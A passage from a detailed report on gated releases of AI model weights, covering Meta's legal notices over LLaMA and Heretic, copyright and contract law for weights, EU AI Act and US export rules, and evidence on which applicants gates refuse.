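### Meta's notices over LLaMA

Meta complained to Hugging Face three days after the LLaMA torrent appeared. Hugging Face staff announced the request on one model's page, in *Legal issue(s)*, and asked both sides to comment in public. The uploader offered to cooperate but also recommended two other LLaMA pages on the site. Hugging Face removed the repositories Meta reported, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*. Other copies remained on the site or appeared there later.

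On 20 March 2023 a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, Presser's download script. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) identifies the copyrighted work only as LLaMA and links to the launch announcement. It does not distinguish the weights from the code, which matters for copyright because people wrote the code. The notice states that nobody may distribute Meta's material without express written permission, although the LLaMA licence had given approved researchers limited permission to do so.

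GitHub normally expects a complainant to list every fork it wants removed. If a project's network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them when the complainant declares that a representative sample infringes. Meta's notice included this declaration, and GitHub disabled all 403 repositories, including 402 forks that Meta had not listed.

The removal was smaller than the number makes it sound. The original repository held a small script, and its forks presumably held copies of it, not the weights. Disabling these repositories removed a convenient set of instructions, but people could still use the torrent, and those who already had the weights kept them.

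The affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that the material wasn't copyrightable. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not seem to have taken further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report. About three years after Presser created the repository, a software directory still listed it with a link to GitHub. GitHub restores material whenever the complainant doesn't sue, so the restoration doesn't show that the counter-notice was right. Meta may have decided that a lawsuit over a script wasn't worth the risk of a court ruling that it had no copyright in LLaMA.

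### The Heretic notice

In May 2026 a company representing Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project. The project responded by removing all its models derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to a summary of its statement in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account.

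The project complied unwillingly. In its statement, it criticised how Meta had developed Llama and announced a mirror in Germany, with more to follow, so that access to its work would not depend on one provider.

AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that Meta's specific claims have not been fully disclosed. Meta's later licences let people modify Llama and share the results, so Meta presumably had to argue that the project had broken one of the conditions, such as the acceptable-use policy or the naming rules. A breach allows Meta to end the licence, after which it could call any further copying an infringement, but only if copyright protects the weights. Nobody tested that argument, because the project backed down. A small project may well do so even if it expects to win, since it has to pay for its own defence.

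### Does a developer own copyright in its weights?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that US copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, mainly because copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office has said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It therefore refuses to register pictures or text that a user obtained just by prompting a model. It compares prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist.

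Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that a new model's weights start as random numbers, and that training repeatedly makes small adjustments that improve the model's results on examples. Developers choose the examples and the method, but nobody decides what a particular weight should be.

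A developer could reply that photographers own copyright in their photographs even though they don't choose the colour of each pixel. Developers also deliberately shape a model's behaviour, and can train it, for example, to express a particular political viewpoint. Henderson and Lemley accept this but regard such control as no more direct than the control a user has through a prompt. The comparison with photography shows that a lack of control over individual numbers doesn't by itself rule out copyright. But a photographer's choices are visible in the picture, whereas a person who reads a list of weights finds no expression in it.

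Copyright also requires originality, meaning at least a little creativity. In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the US Supreme Court held that effort alone is not enough. So the millions of dollars a developer may spend on training don't help its copyright claim.

Copyright also does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation. Weights are numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output, so they look functional. The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it, and someone who mirrors a model copies the whole file just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written text behind them in the same way.

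#### Compilations, databases and trade secrets

A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law protects a compilation if someone chose or arranged the contents creatively, but most developers collect data from the web and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this involves enough creativity. Even if it did, the copyright would cover the dataset, so the developer would still have to show that the weights were substantially similar to it.

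The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right protecting databases that required a substantial investment. That right covers collections of independent items that people can look up one by one. A single weight means little without the others, so the right fits weights poorly too.

Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. They call this technically dubious. The claim would also hurt developers in court by supporting the authors and artists who sue AI companies and already argue that models contain copies of their work.

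Companies have a better claim to the code that runs a model than to its weights. But other programs can usually run the same weights, so a redistributor can leave out the company's code.

Trade secret law could help a company like Anlatan, which kept its weights on its own systems until someone stole them. It is less useful for gated downloads, because the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Meta gave LLaMA to thousands of researchers under a licence that did not require them to keep the weights secret. Once weights are on a public torrent, they are no longer secret, although the person who stole or leaked them may still be liable.

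*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes the general problem: the law has categories for expressive works and discrete inventions, but weights are neither.

#### What courts have decided

The closest ruling on a developer's own rights comes from China. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case between Douyin, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, and the maker of a rival app. The case concerned Douyin's model for turning pictures into comic-style images. The court held that the model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests protected under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law", according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). It did not accept that copyright protected the model, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

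Douyin therefore won without a copyright in its weights. But the defendant was a business that had used the model in a competing product, and *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) notes that the court found economic harm. A developer would have a harder time using this ruling against a hobbyist who hosts a free mirror.

European and American courts have mostly considered whether weights contain copies of other people's works, rather than whether copyright or contract can stop the weights from being redistributed. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying. That same month, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its pictures, because the weights did not store them. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts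 the two decisions. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). The Munich court issued another preliminary ruling on 31 July 2026, in a case involving the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) treats that ruling as a warning that a model file can itself pose a copyright risk.

None of these rulings gives a developer ownership of its weights. If weights contain song lyrics, the songwriters have a claim, possibly even against people who host mirrors. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a California case in which a judge refused to dismiss artists' claims against a company that had downloaded and used a model someone else had trained. An artist could therefore sue a redistributor even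 if the developer had given it permission.

### Who has agreed to a contract?

A developer can bring a contract claim without owning a copyright, but there must be an agreement. US courts generally enforce clickwrap contracts, so someone who ticked a box on Meta's official page would find it hard to deny accepting the licence.

Licence terms may be harder to enforce against people who use mirrors. Under Llama licences, using the weights counts as acceptance, but courts usually want evidence that a person had reasonable notice of the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that a US appeals court distinguished clickwrap from "browsewrap", where a site claims to bind visitors to terms posted somewhere on its pages, and treated browsewrap as unenforceable. A mirror that prominently displays Meta's licence might give enough notice, but someone who runs a single download command may never see the licence,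 and some mirrors omit it.

Whether copyright protects weights matters because a contract binds only the people who made it. Copyright applies to everyone, so a stranger who copies a protected work needs permission even if they never agreed to anything. If an approved researcher posts the weights in breach of contract, and a second person downloads them and sets up a mirror, the developer can sue the researcher. But if the weights have no copyright, the developer may have no claim against the second person unless it can show that the two worked together.

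Open-source licences avoid this problem because they rely on copyright. Anyone who ignores the conditions loses permission to copy the software and becomes an infringer. Henderson and Lemley point out that this doesn't work if there was never a copyright to license. Courts have sometimes allowed terms to follow a piece of software from one user to the next, but they are generally reluctant to let someone who doesn't own a thing control what strangers do with it.

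### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a clear agreement may not stop redistribution. Contract claims arise under state law, and US copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even when copyright doesn't protect the material, because Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them.

Courts disagree about how far this goes:

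- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, so it isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this view.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a contract claim by a website whose song-lyric transcriptions Google had allegedly copied. The website didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its terms tried to control copying in the same way as copyright.
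- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge blocked X's attempt to use its terms against a company that had collected public posts. The judge objected that X was creating a private copyright system by imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of users.

A promise not to redistribute weights is especially vulnerable under the second and third approaches because copying and distribution are central rights under copyright. A promise not to use a model for fraud is more likely to survive because it concerns what the person does with the model. Henderson and Lemley expect many such "responsible use" terms to survive, though they aren't certain. Restrictions on commercial use fall in between.

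The judge in the X case distinguished mass-market terms from a contract negotiated by sophisticated parties. A developer that signs an individual agreement with an early customer, as Mistral may have done before Miqu leaked, would therefore have a stronger case than one that offers everyone the same terms.

An odd exception comes from a 2004 federal appeals court decision, which held that ideas fall entirely outside copyright's subject matter, so copyright law does not override state claims about them. If a court saw weights as pure method, that reasoning could let a developer's contract claim survive because the weights would fall outside it too. Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong and hope other courts will ignore it.

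### Proof and remedies

To win a contract case over a leak, a developer has to identify who posted the weights and show that this person had accepted the terms. For the later Llama models, posting the weights isn't a breach in itself, so Meta would have to prove a narrower breach, such as a missing licence file or a prohibited use.

The developer would also need a useful remedy. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and Meta would struggle to put a value on the loss from one more person having a copy of LLaMA, because it gave the model away for free. Anlatan could at least argue that it had lost subscribers. A court might order a leaker to take down their own copy, but the order wouldn't remove the copies other people already had.

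Copyright offers much stronger remedies than contract law, including statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. But a developer generally has to apply to register a US work before suing. Meta would therefore have had to ask the Copyright Office to register LLaMA's weights as a human-authored work. A refusal would have been embarrassing, although Meta could still have sued.

Computer-crime law adds little to copyright and contract claims. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking statute just by misusing information they were allowed to access. That makes the statute hard to use against an approved researcher who leaks weights, because the researcher had permission to download them. It would be more useful against a thief who breaks into a company's servers, as in a case like NovelAI's. The DMCA also prohibits bypassing technical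 locks on copyrighted works, but a person who downloads from an ungated mirror has no lock to bypass.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms, although some had suspended users' accounts. They suggest that many AI companies benefit when courts refuse to enforce website terms, because these companies train on material collected from other people's sites, sometimes in violation of those sites' terms. But Meta also wants to enforce its own terms to stop other companies from collecting data from Facebook and Instagram, and losing a case over Llama could weaken those terms.

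Legal uncertainty still discourages some people from redistributing weights. *Runaway LLaMA* observed that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked model. Companies may be cautious because going to court is expensive. The forum commenter cosmojg expected employers to follow model licences for this reason, despite believing that weights have no copyright in the United States.

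## What does a gate achieve for licensing and regulation?

A gate helps a developer prove that a particular person accepted its terms on a particular date. This is most useful against large companies, which have money to lose and usually want to stay within a licence. The effects on regulation are smaller and can work against the developer. In the EU, an open model may lose its exemption from some paperwork if its gate collects personal data. In the US, a gate that admits only selected people may bring a model under export rules that don't apply to a freely posted one.

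### What an acceptance record proves

Suppose Meta accuses a company of breaking the Llama 4 licence. If the company got the weights from a mirror, it could reply that it never saw the terms. But if one of its employees completed Meta's form, Meta can produce that person's name, employer and email address, and the time they submitted the form.

The company could still argue that the employee had no right to accept on its behalf. Under Meta's licence, a person who accepts for an employer must have legal authority to bind it, which a junior engineer may not have. The record is even weaker if the engineer used a personal Hugging Face account, because Hugging Face grants access to individuals. Meta asks for the organisation's full legal name on its own form, so that form is better evidence of who the other party is.

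The date of acceptance matters because Meta changes its terms from one version of Llama to the next. The Llama 4 licence, which took effect on 5 April 2025, incorporates a separate use policy, and Meta posts the latest copy of that policy online. If Meta edited the policy, Meta and a user could disagree about which wording applied. The date of acceptance would help settle this only if Meta had kept the text that users saw that day. Hugging Face's access report gives the time of a request but not the wording of the terms.

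Meta could also use the record to defend itself. Llama 4 users accept the model "as is", give up claims for lost profits, and agree to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of it. They agree to settle disputes in California's courts. If a company sued Meta because a product built on Llama had failed, Meta would want to show that the company had accepted these terms.

### The limit of 700 million users

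Since Llama 2, companies with more than 700 million monthly users have needed Meta's permission to use Llama. The threshold applies to the calendar month before each version's release. Meta can refuse for any reason, and the company has no rights under the licence until Meta agrees.

According to Meta's FAQ, the count covers all products of a company and its affiliates, including hardware. A phone maker could therefore exceed the limit without offering any AI features. Robison reported that Snapchat had reached 750 million users by the time of Llama 2, that forecasters expected TikTok to have 834.3 million that year, and that WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at Gartner, thought Meta wanted to stop its large competitors from benefiting from its work.

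A company's position can change from one version to the next because each has its own release date. A company with 650 million monthly users in June 2023 and 750 million in March 2025 could use Llama 2 under the standard licence, and would keep that right as it grew, but it would need Meta's permission for Llama 4. An acceptance record that names the version would show which rule applied.

A company this large can't easily hide how many users it has, and may well advertise the number to investors. Meta would find it harder to prove that the company had used Llama and knew about the limit. A form submitted from a work email address is good evidence that someone there knew the terms, and some evidence that the company meant to use the model.

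Still, the limit would probably deter most large companies even without a gate. Their lawyers are likely to read the licence wherever the engineers got the weights, and a dispute with Meta could force them to cancel a product launch and pay damages. The gate mainly stops a company from claiming that it didn't know the terms. The threat of a lawsuit would do less to deter hobbyists, but the limit doesn't apply to them.

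The limit doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama from a licensee as part of a finished product for end users, so a very large company could lawfully buy such a product from a smaller supplier without asking Meta.

### What the EU exclusion withholds

The EU exclusion in Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the rights to use, copy, distribute and modify the multimodal models, so a company in Munich may not test one privately. The exclusion doesn't cover the rest of the European Economic Area, so a Norwegian company keeps those rights, although, like an EU company, it contracts with Meta's Irish subsidiary.

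Text-only models are unaffected. When ptrdvn asked about Llama 3.3 70B in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a Meta account replied that the model was text only.

Licensing terms can have odd results for corporate groups. According to Meta's FAQ, the American subsidiary of a German carmaker may build a product with a multimodal Llama model and sell it to customers in Europe, but the German parent may not help develop or distribute it.

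The gate makes the exclusion much harder to miss. The main licence grants "worldwide" rights, and the exclusion comes near the end of the separate use policy, so a European who reads only the licence could easily overlook it. Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models showed a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

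In 2024, a week after the EU had finalised the deadlines for its AI Act, Meta announced that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU (Silicon UK, *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*). If Meta hoped to avoid the Act's duties, the exclusion may not go far enough. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that supplies a model outside the EU is still responsible for it if another company builds it into a product sold in the EU. The developer avoids this responsibility only if it has clearly ruled out all distribution and use in the EU, including in other companies' products. Meta expressly allows those products, so on this reading it would probably remain responsible for the models inside them.

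### Can a gated model be open source under the AI Act?

The AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and exempts free and open-source models from some of them. To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its weights must be "publicly available". These conditions don't mention gates, but the Commission's guidelines cover most of what a gate does:

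| Feature of the release | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Verifying users for safety or security | Allowed, if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin |
| Collecting personal data | Counts as charging for the model, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain |
| Requiring users to accept the terms | Not listed as a problem, so the content of the terms decides |
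| Limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes | Disqualifies the model |
| Requiring extra permission above a number of users | Disqualifies the model |
| Prohibiting redistribution | Disqualifies the model |

Llama fails this test with or without a gate because of the limit of 700 million users. The original LLaMA would have failed because its licence allowed only research.

A gate matters more for a model with a permissive licence. The Commission interprets access as a right for "anyone interested". Checking that applicants are real people could fit that interpretation, but selecting applicants by employer or research plan would be hard to justify as a security measure.

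Automatic approval lets everyone in, but Hugging Face still passes usernames and email addresses to the developer, and these are usually personal data. Whether the model keeps its exemption depends on what the developer does with them. Emailing users about a security flaw should be acceptable, but using the list for marketing would not be.

It is less clear whether a developer may keep the data to enforce a use policy, as with the gate on the openly licensed Apertus 1.5. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so the policy itself need not be a problem. But they do not define "security of the model". Apertus's developers have a reasonable case for keeping the records if the phrase includes preventing misuse, but not if it means only protecting the model from attack. They could avoid the question by also offering an ungated copy. The guidelines are only the Commission's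 interpretation, and the EU's courts could read the Act differently.

The exemption removes three duties. Without it, a developer must:

- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- provide documentation to companies that build the model into their products;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The last of these may be the greatest burden for a small foreign laboratory. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

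Developers of models with "systemic risk" get no exemption, however open the model is. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. These developers must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, as incidents that these developers must report. It is uncertain whether this covers an approved user who posts the files without breaking into anything.

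Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Published and unpublished weights in US export law

US export rules can apply to weights transferred by download. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that making software available for download abroad has long counted as an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server generally has not, as long as they can't download it.

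The rules don't cover "published" software and technology. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as material available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include public websites, libraries and subscriptions open to anyone. A gate therefore raises the separate issues of whether the public can get the weights and whether recipients can pass them on.

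Automatic approval probably satisfies the first condition, since it works much like a free subscription. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* is stricter and describes a public website as one with "no access controls". But the regulation itself accepts subscriptions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers it, accepts some access controls. The BIS FAQ on its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), confirms that a library can restrict entry for physical security and still be open to the public.

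The second condition depends on the licence. BIS explained in the rule that copyright protections do not count as restrictions on dissemination, so a requirement to include a copyright notice is unlikely to matter. Llama's licence is harder to classify, because it allows copying but excludes some recipients from some models.

A reviewed gate can more clearly change a model's legal status. In 2023 Meta chose who could have LLaMA and allowed copies only for non-commercial research, so the weights probably counted as unpublished and were subject to the export rules. If Meta had posted the same files for everyone under a permissive licence, they would probably have fallen outside those rules, and Meta would have had fewer legal duties.

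Those duties were fairly light. An American company subject to the rules can send most ordinary software to most countries without a government licence, but it still has to avoid embargoed countries, restricted parties and certain military and weapons uses. LLaMA's terms included similar bans.

The leak did not clearly make LLaMA "published". When BIS revised the definition in 2016, a commenter pointed out that it did not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws.

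### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the weights of the most advanced closed models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule put them in a new category on the US control list, 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, 2025). Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights anywhere, with exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries.

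The control began at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it exempted models whose weights were widely available. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models.

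Under this rule, a developer would have had a good case that a model above the threshold was widely available if anyone could get it through automatic approval. The case would have been much weaker if the developer had sent the model only to a few hundred approved laboratories, and sending it to each foreign laboratory might have required a licence or an exception. Developers of the largest models would therefore have had a reason to avoid reviewed downloads and either publish the weights or keep them on their own servers.

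The rule never had this effect because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a related rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May, a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect despite the policy of not enforcing it.

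The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed category 4E091. The change is already in force, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

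As of December 2026, the US has no export category specifically for model weights, and the older distinction between published and unpublished material still applies. An American developer that sends weights only to approved applicants has much the same duties as Meta had with LLaMA.

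## Who does a gate actually screen out?

A gate is probably most effective at screening out honest people who go to the official page and get refused or give up waiting. It does much less to stop anyone willing to use a mirror or a different model. Neither Meta nor Hugging Face seems to have published refusal rates, so most of the evidence comes from applicants describing their own cases.

### Complaints and waiting times

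*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring who gates screen out, by counting complaints. It covers 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 popular models, with 331 threads on general language models and 331 on multimodal ones. Getting access was the most common topic for the language models, at 69 threads, but came up in only 16 of the multimodal threads. Llama probably explains much of the gap, because it accounted for 7 of the 21 language models and only 2 of the 17 multimodal ones.

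This doesn't mean that a fifth of applicants have trouble, because the threads don't show how many people applied, and someone who gets access within minutes has no reason to post. Liu and colleagues also chose models with at least 50 threads, and complaints about a gate can help a model reach that number.

SAM 3 shows a similar pattern. Roughly two months after the first discussion about the model on Hugging Face, the site listed 47, and about 15 of them had titles about getting access.

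Reported waiting times vary widely. Liu and colleagues quote a user who wrote that Meta normally gave permission in under two hours, but that a request for Llama 4 was still pending after three days. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a student in France reported being refused in under 30 seconds.

Developers could easily produce better figures, since their access reports contain enough to calculate a refusal rate and a typical delay.

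### Casual users

A gate most plausibly screens out casual users, who might leave when they see a login page or a question about their date of birth. This effect also has the least evidence, because people who leave without applying don't appear in access reports and rarely complain on forums.

Some developers clearly think the extra steps put people off. SceneWorks hosts *sam3-mlx*, an ungated copy of SAM 3 identical to Meta's file, only so that the company's Mac app can fetch the weights without the gated process. Æmotion Studio hosts an open mirror of SAM 3.1 for much the same reason. People who use these tools may get the weights without seeing Meta's form.

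A gate therefore stops casual users mainly when they look no further than the official page. SAM 3.1's high download count shows that many people got past the form, or that automated systems did so repeatedly, but it doesn't measure how many others left without downloading the model.

### Independent researchers

Independent researchers are usually willing to fill in a form, but they may have no persuasive affiliation to list. In landrock0720's *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, an applicant with no institution asked Meta to reconsider its refusal to grant access to SAM 3.1. The applicant wanted to use the model to label images of industrial materials, and promised not to share the weights or use them for surveillance or military work.

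Liu and colleagues quote another independent researcher who had given only a name and an affiliation and suspected that one of the two had caused the refusal. A self-employed developer in China, liangzi001, was refused access to SAM 3.1 and then added a public project page that Meta could check, but couldn't submit a corrected form.

These applicants explained their projects in detail only when they appealed. Meta's form for SAM 3.1 asks people who they are but not what they plan to do, so the person or system that made the first decision had little evidence of their intentions.

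Researchers who are refused access can easily download the weights from a mirror instead, and the SAM licence allows redistribution. A cautious researcher may still prefer the official copy, since checking that a mirror is lawful and unmodified takes some effort.

The evidence is enough to show that Meta has refused some independent researchers, but not that it refuses them more often than other applicants or that it refused these ones because they had no institution. Some of them may have made a mistake on the form.

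### Students

Students can often list a university affiliation, but this doesn't guarantee access. Issea-Occupia, an undergraduate at Xidian University in China, reported being refused access to SAM 3.1 and said the project involved separating objects in public research images.

Meta acknowledged a problem in at least one student's case. In kaijiz1997's *Can I ask why I was rejected*, a PhD student at Texas A&M University was refused one of the company's models despite using a university email address. Meta staff replied that the refusal had nothing to do with the student, and later granted access. This is stronger evidence of a wrongful refusal than an applicant's own account, but it does not show how often such mistakes happen.

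The student in France was teaching themselves about language models through paid online courses that required Llama. Meta refused every request for Llama 3 and 3.1, so the student switched to Qwen 8B, an ungated model from Alibaba, to continue the course. The refusals delayed the student a little and lost Meta a user, but the student still had a capable language model.

### Different decisions for the same person

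Some applicants have evidence that Meta considered them eligible. In feiwen's *Access approved on meta but rejected on huggingface*, an AI researcher in the United States reported being rejected on Hugging Face but approved for the same models on Meta's own site. The user in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* had the same experience, and Shao still could not access the Hugging Face copy after Meta approved the request.

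The same user can also get different decisions for different versions of a model. The user in *Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 on Hugging Face* was refused Llama 3.1 and 3.2 but approved for 3.3. They blamed themselves for filling out the forms badly, which is plausible, but they had received no reply to emails and forum posts asking Meta to reopen the requests.

The two systems probably used different information, or one of them made a mistake. It is less likely that Meta was trying to keep the weights from these people, and if it was, it failed, because its own site had already offered them the weights. A forum reply to the Llama 3.3 user claimed that Meta employees make every decision by hand, but a refusal within 30 seconds suggests that a script makes at least some of them.

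### Companies with strict legal departments

The terms are more likely than the form to stop a company with careful lawyers. An engineer can fill in the form in a few minutes, but the company may not want that engineer to accept a contract on its behalf. It may also object to terms that ban some uses or let the developer end the licence.

Such a company can look for a model under a familiar licence such as Apache 2.0, or ask its lawyers to approve a mirror. For example, Cubert's *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* cites the clause that lets Cubert redistribute SAM 3, and summarises users' duties, such as acknowledging the model in research publications and deleting the files if their licence ends. It also states that Meta's page is gated and Cubert's is not. The company's lawyers could therefore approve a download without anyone there completing Meta's form.

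A gate can screen out companies that want to follow the rules. In stone0218's *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, an applicant from a media company in Chongqing, China, asked Meta to reconsider a refusal. The company wanted to track characters and props in short dramas, and the applicant promised to comply with the licence and trade controls.

The broader claim that licences deter cautious companies rests mostly on reasoning about those companies' incentives. Liu and colleagues found only five threads about licensing, compared with 85 about access permission, but this may understate companies' concerns about licences because their lawyers probably don't ask for advice on model forums.

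### People in excluded countries

Users in China report a lot of trouble getting access to SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant naming Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reopen a refused request to use the model for academic robotics research. In Cymbidiumssp's *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, an applicant from Wuhan University wanted to use SAM 3 to find waste dumps and construction sites in satellite images.

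The US government has restricted exports to Harbin Institute of Technology since 2020, so a check of names against export lists might explain that refusal. It would not explain a general pattern of refusing people in China, if there is one. One thread on Hugging Face has a Chinese title meaning "Chinese users get rejected". In the title of another, a user claims that changing an affiliation to an American university led to instant approval, and 27 people had given that thread a thumbs-up.

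If that claim is true, the gate relied heavily on an answer that anyone could make up. It would have kept out honest applicants in China while admitting people willing to lie. But a large share of the people who want SAM 3 may be in China, in which case many of the public complaints would come from there even if Meta treated every country alike.

Chinese users have a convenient alternative to Hugging Face. *SAM3 AutoDL复现完整流程* (2026), a guide to setting up SAM 3, says that access requests on Hugging Face are often refused, but within minutes, so trying wastes little time. It also links to a copy on ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, under an account called "facebook", though the name alone doesn't prove that Meta runs it.

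The restriction on Europeans is more clearly documented, because Meta's licence withholds the multimodal Llama models from them. Forum users sometimes say that Meta refuses everyone in the EU, but the licence doesn't go that far. The French student requested text-only models, which the exclusion doesn't cover. An overly broad location check might have caused the refusals, but the student had no way to find out.

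### Determined and state-backed users

A determined user can give a false affiliation, ask an approved colleague for the files or download them from a mirror. A state-backed group can also pay for hardware and specialists, so obtaining the weights may be one of the easier parts of its project.

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions about military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had built it on a Llama model. Two of the researchers' institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta said any use of its models by the army was unauthorised.

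#### Which version the researchers used

ChatBIT's base model was almost certainly the original LLaMA, although news reports and later analysis called it Llama 2. 张, 李 and colleagues (2024) call their base model "LLaMA-13B" in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, the paper that introduced ChatBIT.

Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. Llama 2 didn't appear until July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, makes a similar mistake, describing the base model as Llama 2 but linking it to Meta's February 2023 paper, which introduced the original LLaMA.

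#### Where they could have got it

The researchers could easily have obtained LLaMA without Meta's approval. The torrent appeared in March 2023, more than a year before their paper came out in June 2024, and copies had also been on Hugging Face. At two bytes per weight, the 13-billion-parameter model is about 26 gigabytes, which takes about 35 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection.

They could also have applied. Some of the six, including the paper's first author, worked at Beijing Institute of Technology, and Meta accepted applications from academics. A request from a university address for research on language models might have looked ordinary, especially if it left out the military purpose. The licence's ban on military use didn't stop the team, but no published account establishes which route they took, so we can't tell whether the gate also failed to stop them or they never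 used it.

Refusing everyone at the same university would be a poor response. Ricky0626, a graduate student there, requested access to SAM 3.1 in order to replace human hands with robotic grippers in research videos. A ban would block that student's request, but a military team could still download the weights from a mirror.

#### What the model gave them

ChatBIT's reported gains were modest. 张 and colleagues built it by training LLaMA further on about 100,000 dialogue records. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. These scores don't show that its advice would be reliable in a real operation. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the training data "a drop in the ocean" compared with what most models use. Reuters could not confirm the tool's abilities.

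Other defence researchers did use Llama 2. Cheung describes work at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned defence group, on jamming enemy radar in air combat. In one simulation, adding Llama 2 raised the system's reward score by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at a science institute under NORINCO, another state-owned group, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

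Meta might have caught an application from either group by checking the organisation's name, if the applicant gave the real one. But ungated copies of Llama 2 were available from the day of its release. Cheung calls the licence's restrictions "paper tigers", which is a fair description when the user is an organisation that Meta can't realistically sue.

### How a small chance of misuse affects the numbers

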